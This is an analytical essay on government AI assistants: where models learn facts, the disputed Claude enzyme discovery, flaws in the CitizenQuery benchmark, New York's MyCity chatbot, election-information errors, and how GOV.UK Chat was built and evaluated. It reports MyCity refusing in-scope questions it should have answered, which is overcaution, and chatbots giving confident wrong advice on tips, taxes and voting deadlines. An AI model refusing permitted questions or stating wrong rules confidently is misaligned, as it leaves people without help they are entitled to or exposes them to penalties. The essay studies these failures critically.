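Neither law requires a list of individual documents. If a developer's summary lists GOV.UK, a publisher there knows that the developer scraped part of the site, but not whether it scraped the passport page or kept that page after filtering. If the summary doesn't list GOV.UK, the page may still have reached the model through a public dataset or a copy on another website.

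Readers can sometimes answer the question indirectly from the summaries. If a developer names Common Crawl, anyone can check whether the page was in the archive, as Majithia and Simperl did. A match shows only that the developer could have trained on the page. Dates are more useful for ruling a page out, since a model can't have learned from a page that went online after the developer finished collecting data. To settle the question for any other page, a court or regulator would need access to the data itself, or at least a service that lets people search it.

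### The disputed enzyme discovery

It can also be unclear whether a model's apparently new finding came from its training data. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. A gene for an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA sat near a long series of repeated DNA sequences. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing technology, as a similar pattern of repeats. Anthropic said Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

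Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its findings but had shared some of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre told the *New York Times* he was concerned that this information had been used to train later models, in a story that appeared in the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that collects the reporting, quotes Anthropic's reply that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". The company added that its biology team had no access to such transcripts and that it knew of no published work describing the system.

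Claude could have noticed the repeats in the DNA, recalled something about them from training, or picked up a hint in its instructions, and the result could look the same in all three cases.

Anthropic's best evidence that Claude noticed the repeats itself comes from its session transcripts. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that these transcripts show Claude examining the DNA sequences and recognising the repeats. The paper also reports internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA, which makes it credible that Claude could spot the pattern without having read about it. But a model that vaguely remembered the pattern might have examined the same sequences and reported the same repeats, so the transcripts don't rule out recall.

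The main evidence for recall is that Mestre's team gave Claude unpublished information and a later version of Claude reported much the same finding. If Anthropic's denial is accurate, those conversations can't have been the source, but Claude could still have learned something relevant from public material. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and the bioengineer Seth Shipman told the *Times* that "many of us know about these systems".

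Mestre himself doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to Hunt's CNN story, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes to search. According to the company's announcement, they otherwise did only laboratory work, but the technical report describes a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The report says the first phase, which produced the initial finding, ran without human intervention. How much the scientists steered that phase depends on what Claude was told to look for in the initial prompt.

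An outsider could try a recall prompt by asking the same version of Claude, without search or DNA databases, what lies next to this enzyme's gene in these viruses. Newer versions wouldn't be suitable because they may have learned about the finding from the news. A detailed and correct answer would be strong evidence of recall, but a wrong one would prove little. Mestre's team could also run a fairer membership test than most by comparing drafts they shared with Claude to similar drafts they kept private. They would probably need Anthropic's help to get the probabilities, and a clear answer is unlikely given the typical accuracy of such tests.

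Developers use the EU template to state whether they trained on users' conversations, but a "yes" wouldn't show that Mestre's conversations were included. Only Anthropic's training records could settle that. Independent rediscovery is the simplest explanation, since the repeats are visible in the DNA and more than one group was studying these enzymes. But for now, anyone who accepts that explanation must rely on Anthropic's account of what Claude was trained on.

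## Choosing the sources for a government assistant

A department that builds an assistant for the public can't control where the model learned its facts, but it can choose which documents the assistant retrieves. The strictest policy is to let the assistant answer only from official pages that have a date and a permanent address, and decline when those pages don't contain the answer. The alternatives are to let the model search the whole web or answer from what it learned in training. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, draws on official guidance.

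### The case for official pages

Researchers use the term "citizen query" for a question about how government rules or services apply to someone's circumstances. Such questions are unusual because the state makes the rules. If a travel site and HM Passport Office disagree about how long a child's passport lasts, the travel site is wrong. A policy of using only official sources would have excluded the passport-photo company's page that gives ten years instead of five.

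Rules also change, and a date on a page shows readers whether the page was written before the change. On the open web, an assistant may find dozens of pages with the old rule, and nobody has a duty to update them.

Someone who misses a deadline because the assistant was wrong may lose months of a benefit and never learn of the mistake. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, describe the possible consequences of such mistakes as "severe, negative, likely invisible".

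A user may also have to contest a decision. A caseworker can easily dismiss a forum post or a chatbot's answer, but not the department's own page. To use that page as evidence, she needs a link to the version she read, because the department may have edited it since.

### How well models answer from memory

Majithia and colleagues tested the cheapest alternative, skipping the search and relying on what the model learned in training. They collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B write questions and reference answers from each one. The questions were written in the voices of invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, and phrased like posts on Reddit and other forums. The resulting dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-answer pairs covering all 16 of the site's main subjects.

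Eleven models then answered without seeing the pages. Seven of them took 7,355 questions each, and four OpenAI models took 500. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, split each answer into separate claims and judged which of them the reference answer supported. Precision and recall here compare an answer with the reference answer, not with citations:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

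recall = supported claims / facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

The score is F1, which combines precision and recall as before. Suppose the reference answer contains five facts and a model makes eight claims, four of which the judge accepts. Precision is 50%, recall is 80% and F1 is about 0.62.

The table shows seven of the models in the zero-shot test, in which the prompt contained no sample answers.

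| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Claims beyond the number in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

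Every model's median was higher than its mean, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the mean down. The published figures imply that about three-quarters of GPT-5.2's answers scored at least 0.86, while the rest averaged less than 0.5. A person who asks one question can't tell which group the answer belongs to.

The models almost never declined to answer. Even the low rates in the table may be too high, because the program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150.

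The scores are harder to trust. Reference answers averaged about 500 characters. If a typical one contains ten facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 makes about 27 claims in reply. If each fact could support only one claim, the judge could accept at most ten, which would limit precision to 38% and the score to 0.55, even if the answer covered the whole reference. For the score to reach 0.87 under that rule, the reference would need about 57 facts, or one for every nine characters.

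The calculation is rough because it uses averages, and one fact can support several claims, but the human reviewers who checked the claims found that they rarely overlapped. The most likely explanation is that the small judge accepted many claims that the reference didn't contain. Some of those claims may well be true, but the score can't establish that. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote shorter answers, requires only 12 facts, so its score doesn't need this explanation. This makes it risky to compare the two models by score.

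There are other signs that the judge was lenient. When the researchers added three sample answers to the prompt, the scores of nine of the 11 models rose or fell with the length of their answers. The models were already making more claims than the reference, so a strict judge should often have given shorter answers higher scores. The Open Data Institute, which led the work, concludes that models sometimes get more wrong when made to say less, but a judge that accepts extra claims too readily would produce the same pattern. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the models tested. It outscored GPT-5.2, which is hard to believe of such a small model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers.

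Majithia and colleagues adopted the formula partly to stop a model from raising its score by repeating one correct fact, but their definition still allows this. If the reference has four facts and an answer states one of them four times, the judge can count four supported claims, which gives perfect precision and recall. In official guidance, the three missing facts might be exceptions to a rule.

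The researchers report strong agreement between the judge and people on a sample of 100 outputs, but don't give the rate. They also treat each reference answer, which an AI model wrote, as a perfect summary of its page. So the benchmark is good evidence that models will answer almost any citizen query from memory, but a score of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of what they tell people is right. The researchers also didn't test the same models with the GOV.UK pages in the prompt, and a department would need that comparison to judge how much retrieval helps.

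### Guidance is not the law

Majithia and colleagues justify using GOV.UK as the standard by calling government text the "only one source of authoritative truth". That is too strong, because Parliament and ministers make the rules in statutes and regulations, and guidance summarises them. A summary has to omit some conditions and is occasionally wrong. An assistant that can retrieve only guidance will repeat any mistake in it to everyone who asks, with an official link beside the answer.

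A department can reduce this risk by adding legislation to the collection and labelling it separately. Most people would still get the guidance, which is much easier to read, but the assistant could link to the regulation when an answer depends on its exact wording. In the ODI's unlearning study, checking the regulations would have shown that the answer about Child Benefit was wrong, though the grader marked it as correct. Models can misread legislation too, so adding it helps people check an answer more than it helps the model get it right.

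Unlike an error on a travel site, an error in official guidance is somebody's responsibility to correct. The applicant can also prove that the department published it, which may help her explain why she acted as she did.

A more political objection is that governments can rewrite or remove their pages. An assistant restricted to live official pages would pick up dishonest edits as quickly as corrections. If a ministry deleted its guidance on an entitlement that still exists in law, for example, the assistant would stop mentioning it.

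Dated copies partly answer this objection. The software can save the version of each page it used and give the reader a permanent link to it. An outside archive should also hold a copy, since a department that wants to hide a change controls its own records. An applicant can then show what the guidance was on the day she asked. These copies don't help someone who never hears of the deleted entitlement. A department that takes the objection seriously would therefore also include the legislation as a source, since ministers can't quietly edit it.

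### When the assistant has no answer

A narrow collection of sources leaves some questions unanswered. The Open Data Institute argues that for citizen queries, "no advice is better than bad advice". That is usually right if the person can phone an office the next morning, but less convincing if the deadline is tonight or the assistant missed an answer that was on an official page.

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave bad advice and refused questions it should have answered. The city launched it in September 2023 to help business owners with rules and regulations. When reporters tested it in 2024, it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that it also suggested landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.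 It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

The city improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions that the chatbot would take. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined the results. In one set of 48 questions within the chatbot's remit, it failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was. It refused a question about business waste, then answered it in detail when the auditors asked again. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also change the answer. The auditors point out that such inconsistency may most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

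These faults probably came from the search step, the filter that decided which questions were in scope, or the model itself. The city's official pages are an unlikely cause, since capital letters and word order don't change what a page contains. A department can therefore choose its sources well and still have a poor assistant.

The city and its auditors also disagreed about how poorly the assistant performed. The technology office claimed accuracy of over 95%, but it left out some of the questions people had asked. The auditors counted all of them and put accuracy in August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office reported negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses, while the auditors reported 71%, though both figures describe much the same complaints. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers. The 50 negative ratings were 71% of all ratings and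 about 2.3% of the number of questions. So few people left a rating that neither percentage is a good estimate of how many users were dissatisfied.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February and now sends visitors to its ordinary website.

A department can limit the harm of refusals by giving the person a phone number or a relevant page, and by recording every question the assistant declines. If many refusals concern one subject, either the search is failing or an editor needs to write a page. A department could also add guidance from established charities, labelled to distinguish it from official text. The assistant could then answer more questions, but the department would have to check pages that it can't edit.

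### People who ask a general chatbot

Many people will never open an official assistant. In a survey reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, *Washington Post*, 2026), two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Users often find a chatbot's answers easier to follow than a page of search results (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A government can restrict its own assistant to official pages, but it can't restrict ChatGPT in the same way.

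Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording matched common searches. Gardner (2026), the organisation's founder, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or factually wrong. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

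Accuracy varied widely between chatbots. One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies when NPR put the findings to them. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through its developer interface. The nonprofit said an internal comparison had found similar answers on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That objection applies much better to a separate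 NPR test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, than to routine questions about deadlines.

A second test gives a similar error rate when only outdated or inaccurate answers are counted. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found problems in 29% of answers to general questions in English. More than half of the problem answers were incomplete or unclear. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% of all answers, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. Two answers gave the wrong election date.

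General chatbots often fail to send people to the official source. The States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative information less than half the time. Schaul and Duncan found that many errors in more than 3,000 AI-written voter guides came from cited websites that also appeared to be partly AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply reliable election information, but significant errors remained. Giving an assistant a reliable source may not help much if it can still use unreliable ones.

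None of these studies put the same questions to an assistant restricted to official pages, so they can't show how many errors the restriction would prevent. It should prevent errors such as out-of-date deadlines, provided the election office keeps its page current. It would do less for people who ask in languages other than English. In the nonprofit's study, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A department that serves people in several languages has to write pages in each language before an assistant can cite them.

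### Official data that software can't use

A general assistant may also miss official information because of how the government publishes it. The British government plans a National Data Library to make public datasets easier to use, and the Open Data Institute released a prototype in March 2026. In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl describes how her team combined more than 100,000 files from six public sources into a 38-gigabyte collection. In one demonstration, an AI agent used the collection to connect data on electric-car chargers with parliamentary debates and wrote a short report on business opportunities in under a minute.

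Many of the original files had vague titles, missing descriptions and inconsistent date formats, which made them hard for both people and software to use. A search for crime statistics mostly returned files from individual local authorities, which couldn't be combined into national figures. One important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not changed since 2018, and the prototype couldn't get the newer version through the official data service. Think Digital Partners (2026) reports that when official data was hard to find or interpret, AI systems used news articles and commercial databases instead.

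The Open Data Institute, which has long campaigned for better public data, concludes in *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* that the government has a responsibility to fix this. The size of the problem is unclear because these accounts don't give the share of questions on which the agents went elsewhere. But economic data from the Office for National Statistics is a useful comparison. It also lacked detailed descriptions, but it had clear titles and a standard format, and the team found it easy to use.

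The same files pose a different risk for an assistant limited to official sources. It can't use newspaper reports, so it might answer a question about current crime with the 2018 figures, which are eight years old, and give a genuine link to the Home Office as its source. Developers can guard against this by setting a date for each dataset after which the assistant must warn the user or decline to answer.

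Better publishing should help both kinds of assistant. According to the Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library*, the government began turning data.gov.uk into the library in early 2026, starting with curated collections of data in high demand. A department can't choose ChatGPT's sources, but it can make its own pages and data the easiest to find and read. This is the most practical reply to the objection that people use general chatbots anyway.

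### Who pays for a wrong answer

When an official assistant is wrong, the person who follows its advice is usually the first to suffer. An employer who took workers' tips because MyCity said it was legal would still have broken the law. After the reporters' first story, the city added a notice to the chatbot's page, telling users to check answers against the links provided and not to treat them as "legal or professional advice" (THE CITY, 2024). The warning was sensible, but users who followed it had to do the research that the chatbot was supposed to spare them.

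Kevin Kim, who ran New York City's department for small businesses, had foreseen the problem. He mentioned a passenger who took Air Canada to court after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement travel. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup (2024). In that case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

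People who rely on a government's mistake can be in a weaker legal position. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder had asked officials how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him a rule that Congress had already changed. He followed it and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court ruled against him because the law didn't authorise the payments, and an official's bad advice couldn't change that. The case involved human advisers and federal money, so it doesn't settle what would happen to someone misled by a city's chatbot, and other countries have different rules.

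A citation only sometimes helps a person who acted on a wrong answer from the assistant. If the official page was wrong, a dated copy proves what the government told her. If the page was right and the assistant misstated it, the same copy can count against her, because she could have clicked the link and found the correct rule. She also needs a record of the answer, with the date and the version of the page it was based on. A department that wants people to rely on its assistant could let them save that record and promise not to penalise anyone who followed the answer in good faith. The department would then bear some of the losses from errors that only it can fix.

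## How GOV.UK Chat was built and tested

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance from the British government's website, GOV.UK. Its developers at the Government Digital Service, which runs the site, have published an unusual amount about how the assistant selects pages and how often its answers fall short.

### From prototype to launch

The developers built a first prototype in July 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 writing the answers. After three rounds of internal testing and a trial with a dozen users, they invited 1,000 people to try it that November. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed found the answers useful. But the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK, and a few contained false information presented as fact, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.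 Some questions also went unanswered because the software handled whole pages, and the longest didn't fit in the prompt.

A larger pilot began on the website in November 2024. The Government Digital Service (2024) linked to the chatbot from selected business pages, so the questions were probably weighted towards business. The pilot's 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In October 2025, 641 iPhone users tried a new version inside the GOV.UK app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. By then the developers had switched to Anthropic's Claude.

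All users of the app gained access to GOV.UK Chat on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and it officially launched on 14 May. In the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the developers write that more than 7,800 people had used the assistant by then and asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried the assistant.

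### Which pages the assistant can use

GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, and the assistant searches about 100,000 of them. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, a public record of how the assistant worked in October 2025, says the pages are filtered mainly to protect privacy. The filter removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with some content that doesn't suit a chatbot. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, the assistant also can't search other government websites, such as the Office for National Statistics site, or see the user's own records. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the assistant doesn't use the manuals in which HMRC, the tax authority, explains the rules to its staff.

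The software splits pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks, about seven per page. Each chunk reaches the model with a description of its page and the headings above it, to restore some of the context lost in splitting. An embedding model from Amazon finds the chunks closest in meaning to the question. The software then re-ranks them, partly by document type, to favour current and relevant guidance, so a guide to renewing a passport should rank above an old press release about passports. The developers chose the weights for document types after reviewing every type on the site, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

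The software updates its search index whenever a department publishes or edits a page, and removes pages that a department withdraws. It leaves out pages that aren't in English, including guidance in Welsh. The developers' documentation, *govuk-chat*, says that if an unexpected error interrupts an update, the software discards the update and doesn't try again. The assistant could therefore keep using the old version of a page until someone notices. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026) tells users that official sources mean "you know the information is up to date". That will usually be true, but the index can fall behind the website.

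Claude first sorts each question, so that a greeting or a request for advice doesn't trigger an ordinary search. It then writes an answer, and the system uses a language model again to check it for quality, tone and unwanted advice before the user sees anything. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the assistant can give a partial answer and point to the closest guidance.

### Telling a model to ignore its training

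The developers also instruct Claude to ignore its training data. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that the assistant "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions". Software can limit the documents in the prompt to those from GOV.UK, but it can't ensure that Claude takes every fact in its answer from them.

The instruction is more text in the prompt, and Claude interprets it with the same weights that hold whatever it learned in training about passports and tax, so a developer can't switch off a separate store of facts. Claude also needs its training to understand the question. If someone asks about a "heating payment", for example, it has to recognise that they probably mean the Winter Fuel Payment, a benefit for older people.

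In a 2024 comment on the first experiment, the project's lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, was more careful than the public guidance, writing that the instructions made the system rely "mainly on the context and not knowledge in its weights". The small models that Abbas and colleagues tested sometimes answered from memory even when the passages contradicted it. Nobody has published how often GOV.UK Chat answers from memory. Memory is most likely to affect an answer when the retrieved guidance doesn't quite cover the user's question, because the model can fill the gap with something plausible.

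Outsiders can't examine the instruction. *govuk-chat* (2025) records that the developers decided in January 2025 to publish most of the assistant's code but keep the prompts private, because their tests showed that the prompts would help people trying to make the assistant misbehave. That is a reasonable precaution, and reading the prompts wouldn't show whether Claude follows them. A better test would be to change some figures in the frozen copy of the search index that the developers already keep for testing, and see whether the answers change too.

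### How the developers judge an answer

The developers measure the assistant against six criteria. The failures in this table are invented examples.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content | It adds a fee that none of the retrieved pages mention |
| Relevance and answer rate | It addresses the question and handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains adult passports to a parent asking about a child's |
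| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It gives ten years for a child's passport |
| Factual completeness | It includes all necessary details | It gives the usual rule and omits an exception that applies to the user |
| Reliability | Its performance and answers are consistent | It gives a different answer when the user changes a capital letter |
| Reputational safety | It avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content that could embarrass the government | It recommends a political party |

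An answer can be grounded but inaccurate if the search finds the wrong page. None of the six criteria covers whether the model used the page it cites, so an answer from memory that happens to match the guidance would meet them all.

The developers test new versions by running them on questions paired with ideal answers and having a language model score the results. Specialists from the Government Digital Service and other departments also review answers by hand. The headline accuracy figure combines human and automated assessment, but the developers don't say in what proportions.

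GOV.UK Chat's accuracy is 90% "across all topics", up from 76% in the earliest benchmark, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it "meets all the standards of published content", so one missing condition can fail an otherwise correct answer. Because failed answers are often partly correct, the figure does not mean that 10% of what the assistant tells people is false.

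The improvement from 76% is harder to interpret. The developers changed the model, the search and the audience between tests, so the later questions may have been easier or harder. The starting figure is also in some doubt, because *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the accuracy of the first user test as 80%. The two figures may come from different samples.

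The assistant now answers 88% of in-scope questions. Many of the failures in the website pilot came from ambiguous wording, so the developers made it ask users what they meant. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, then out of 100 in-scope questions it would answer about 79 accurately and nine inaccurately, and leave 12 unanswered.

An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. The developers chose accuracy over speed, although people in their tests were more satisfied when answers arrived faster. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages appear to come from only 45 responses, so the 73% could be off by about 13 points. Both are almost the same as in 2023, when the answers were less accurate. Users may not notice an improvement in accuracy because they usually don't know the right answer when they ask.

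### What 90% leaves out

The developers reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot. If the 90% comes from that review, random variation would move it by less than two percentage points. The bigger problem is that the percentage treats all failures alike, so an answer that leaves out a phone number could count the same as one that leads to an unexpected tax bill. A department deciding whether to launch would find it useful to know how many of the inaccurate answers could have made someone lose money or a benefit.

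Overall accuracy can also be high even if the assistant does worse on one subject. If 30% of questions are about tax, and the assistant gets 80% of those and 94% of the others right, its overall accuracy is still about 90%. The developers haven't published accuracy by subject, although tax is one of the subjects people ask about most.

They write that the assistant scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but they don't name the other assistants or give their scores. If the claim is true, restricting the sources may be worthwhile. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), another ministerial answer, mentions "independent evaluation" without giving its results.

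### Three questions about tax

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, an outside group that publishes tax guides for the public, tested the assistant in the month of its launch. It asked common questions on subjects such as tax returns and exemptions from new digital reporting rules. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail.

In the first question, an imagined saver with £5,000 in bank interest asked whether she had to file a tax return. The assistant correctly explained that savings income alone requires a return only if it exceeds £10,000. It added that other circumstances could still require one, and described how HMRC collects tax from people who don't file. The group called this answer comprehensive and useful.

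An imagined pensioner got a less reliable answer. She had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether she had to repay her "heating payment". The assistant began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." People have to repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000, and the question mentioned only a pension. If she also received £2,500 from renting out a room, she might have to repay the money, depending on how much of the rent was taxable. The answer went on to suggest checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but a user who stopped after the first sentence would have missed that. The assistant could have asked whether she had any other income. It now asks for more detail when it finds a question ambiguous, but this one may not have looked ambiguous because it contained a figure below the threshold.

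In its third answer, the assistant wrongly said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group explains in its guide to gifts that someone who gives property to a relative other than a spouse or civil partner has to work out the gain from its market value. If a landlord bought a house for £150,000 and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000, she has made a gain of £100,000 for tax purposes, even though she receives nothing. Some people would owe no tax, for example because the house had always been their own home, but the assistant did not limit its answer to them.

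The group found lower accuracy than the official 90%, but stressed that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. It didn't publish a percentage, and one can't be calculated from three selected answers. Those answers show the kinds of error that an assistant restricted to official pages can make.

### How official pages can produce a wrong answer

The rule about gifts was already on GOV.UK, in the guide *Tax when you sell property*. One part of the guide says people don't usually pay tax on gifts to a husband, wife, civil partner or charity, but it doesn't mention sisters. Another part says a gain is usually the difference between what the owner paid for the property and what she got for it. By that sentence alone, giving a house away produces no gain, but the next section, "Market value", says to use the property's value if it was a gift.

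Because the software splits pages at headings, the search could have found the general sentence and missed the exception. Claude would then have had an official passage that seemed to justify the wrong answer. Or Claude may have received the exception and overlooked it, applied the rule for spouses to sisters, or answered from memory. Only the developers can check which happened, because they have the logs.

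If the search missed the exception, a check that compares the answer only with the retrieved chunks won't detect the problem. The completeness criterion should detect it, provided that the ideal answer or the human assessor includes the missing condition. Restricting the assistant to GOV.UK keeps out bad advice from other websites, but it doesn't ensure that the search finds every relevant official sentence.

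The Government Digital Service (2025) told departments that the assistant "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK". It can also be worse than that content, as the sister answer shows. HMRC could still help by adding a warning beside the rule for spouses that gifts to other relatives may be taxable. The model would then receive the rule and the warning in the same chunk. *Capital Gains Tax*, another GOV.UK guide, similarly follows its list of exempt gifts with "The normal rules apply for gifts to others." But that line is of little use to the model unless it also retrieves the normal rules.

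### Links for checking, and who has to check

Every answer comes with links under the heading "check this answer". The links began as a tool for developers to see which pages the software had selected as relevant. In early tests, users followed them for more detail or reassurance, so the team kept them. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the links as a way for people to check an answer before acting on it and to reach the service they need next.

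GOV.UK Chat gives one list of links for the whole answer, so users have to work out which page supports which sentence. The developers' documentation, *Application*, defines a "source" as a chunk "used as the supporting content for an Answer". The model reports which content it used, and such reports aren't always reliable. The links should at least lead to real GOV.UK pages.

The links and the restriction to GOV.UK make errors much easier for outsiders to prove. The tax group's staff probably recognised the mistake about the sister from their own knowledge, but a GOV.UK page with the market value rule is enough to show that the answer was wrong. They didn't have to argue about whether the assistant had relied on some other website, because the developers had already named GOV.UK as the standard. With the winter fuel question, the assistant's own link led to the guidance that showed what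 its first sentence had left out.

An ordinary user would find it harder to spot the mistake about her sister, because she would have to doubt a confidently worded answer, open the guide and read as far as the heading on market value. In the developers' early research, some people believed that the answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. After the developers rewrote the introductory messages, just under 80% of research participants understood that the assistant could give inaccurate information.

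The public record lists the user as the human reviewer, who sees the links and is encouraged to verify the answer. Under appeals, it states that the tool makes no decisions and only summarises guidance. This is narrowly true, but "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" will sound like a decision to the person who asked. The government also hopes the assistant will reduce calls to its helplines, where an adviser might have asked about that person's other income.

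The tax group warns that if she follows a wrong answer, she is still responsible for complying with the tax rules and could face a penalty. It advises people to take screenshots. The Government Digital Service keeps a copy of each conversation for 12 months, but HMRC can open an enquiry into a tax return up to a year after receiving it, by which time that copy may be gone.

### The next version

In August 2026 the developers still called the assistant experimental. The app now introduces it with three short messages about its scope, mistakes and use of data. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes the risk of inaccuracy as "small". This understates the risk, since one in ten answers fails the system's own standard.

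The Government Digital Service plans a new version for March 2027. It will guide users towards more complete answers, which could help with questions like the one about the heating payment. It will also show the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. The current system checks the whole answer before displaying it, and the developers acknowledge they will have to redesign some of those checks. Unless the new version also puts conditions first, the pensioner would read that she can keep her payment before the model writes the sentence about the threshold.

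## What citations do to public trust

GOV.UK Chat puts links under its answers so that people can check them, but a link can also persuade people that they don't need to check. To find out whether citations help the public, researchers have to measure both how much people trust cited answers and whether they act on the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

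Trust is an attitude towards the person or system that gives an answer, and reliance is acting on the answer. They usually go together, but someone who distrusts a chatbot may still follow its advice because the deadline is tonight and the helpline is closed. Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant, and depends on how often it is right and whether it indicates when it can't answer reliably. Trust can rise without the assistant's answers becoming more accurate, so a department that sets out to increase trust could succeed without improving the assistant.

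*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides how people respond to an answer before making a decision into scepticism, verification and reliance. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the mistake. All 18 studies in the paper's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when an experiment finds that people rejected more wrong answers, it often can't show whether they checked the answers or just became more suspicious.

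Another way to measure trust comes from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) interprets her as saying that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. A driver who trusts her mechanic, for example, leaves the car instead of staying to watch. On this view, a citation offers the reader a way to monitor the assistant. She may trust the answer more because she could check it, and then not check it.

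Whether people check citations is a limited measure of trust, because they also skip checking when they are in a hurry, don't care much about the answer or can't follow the source. Not checking is good evidence of trust only if checking was easy and the answer mattered.

### Links raise trust, even bad ones

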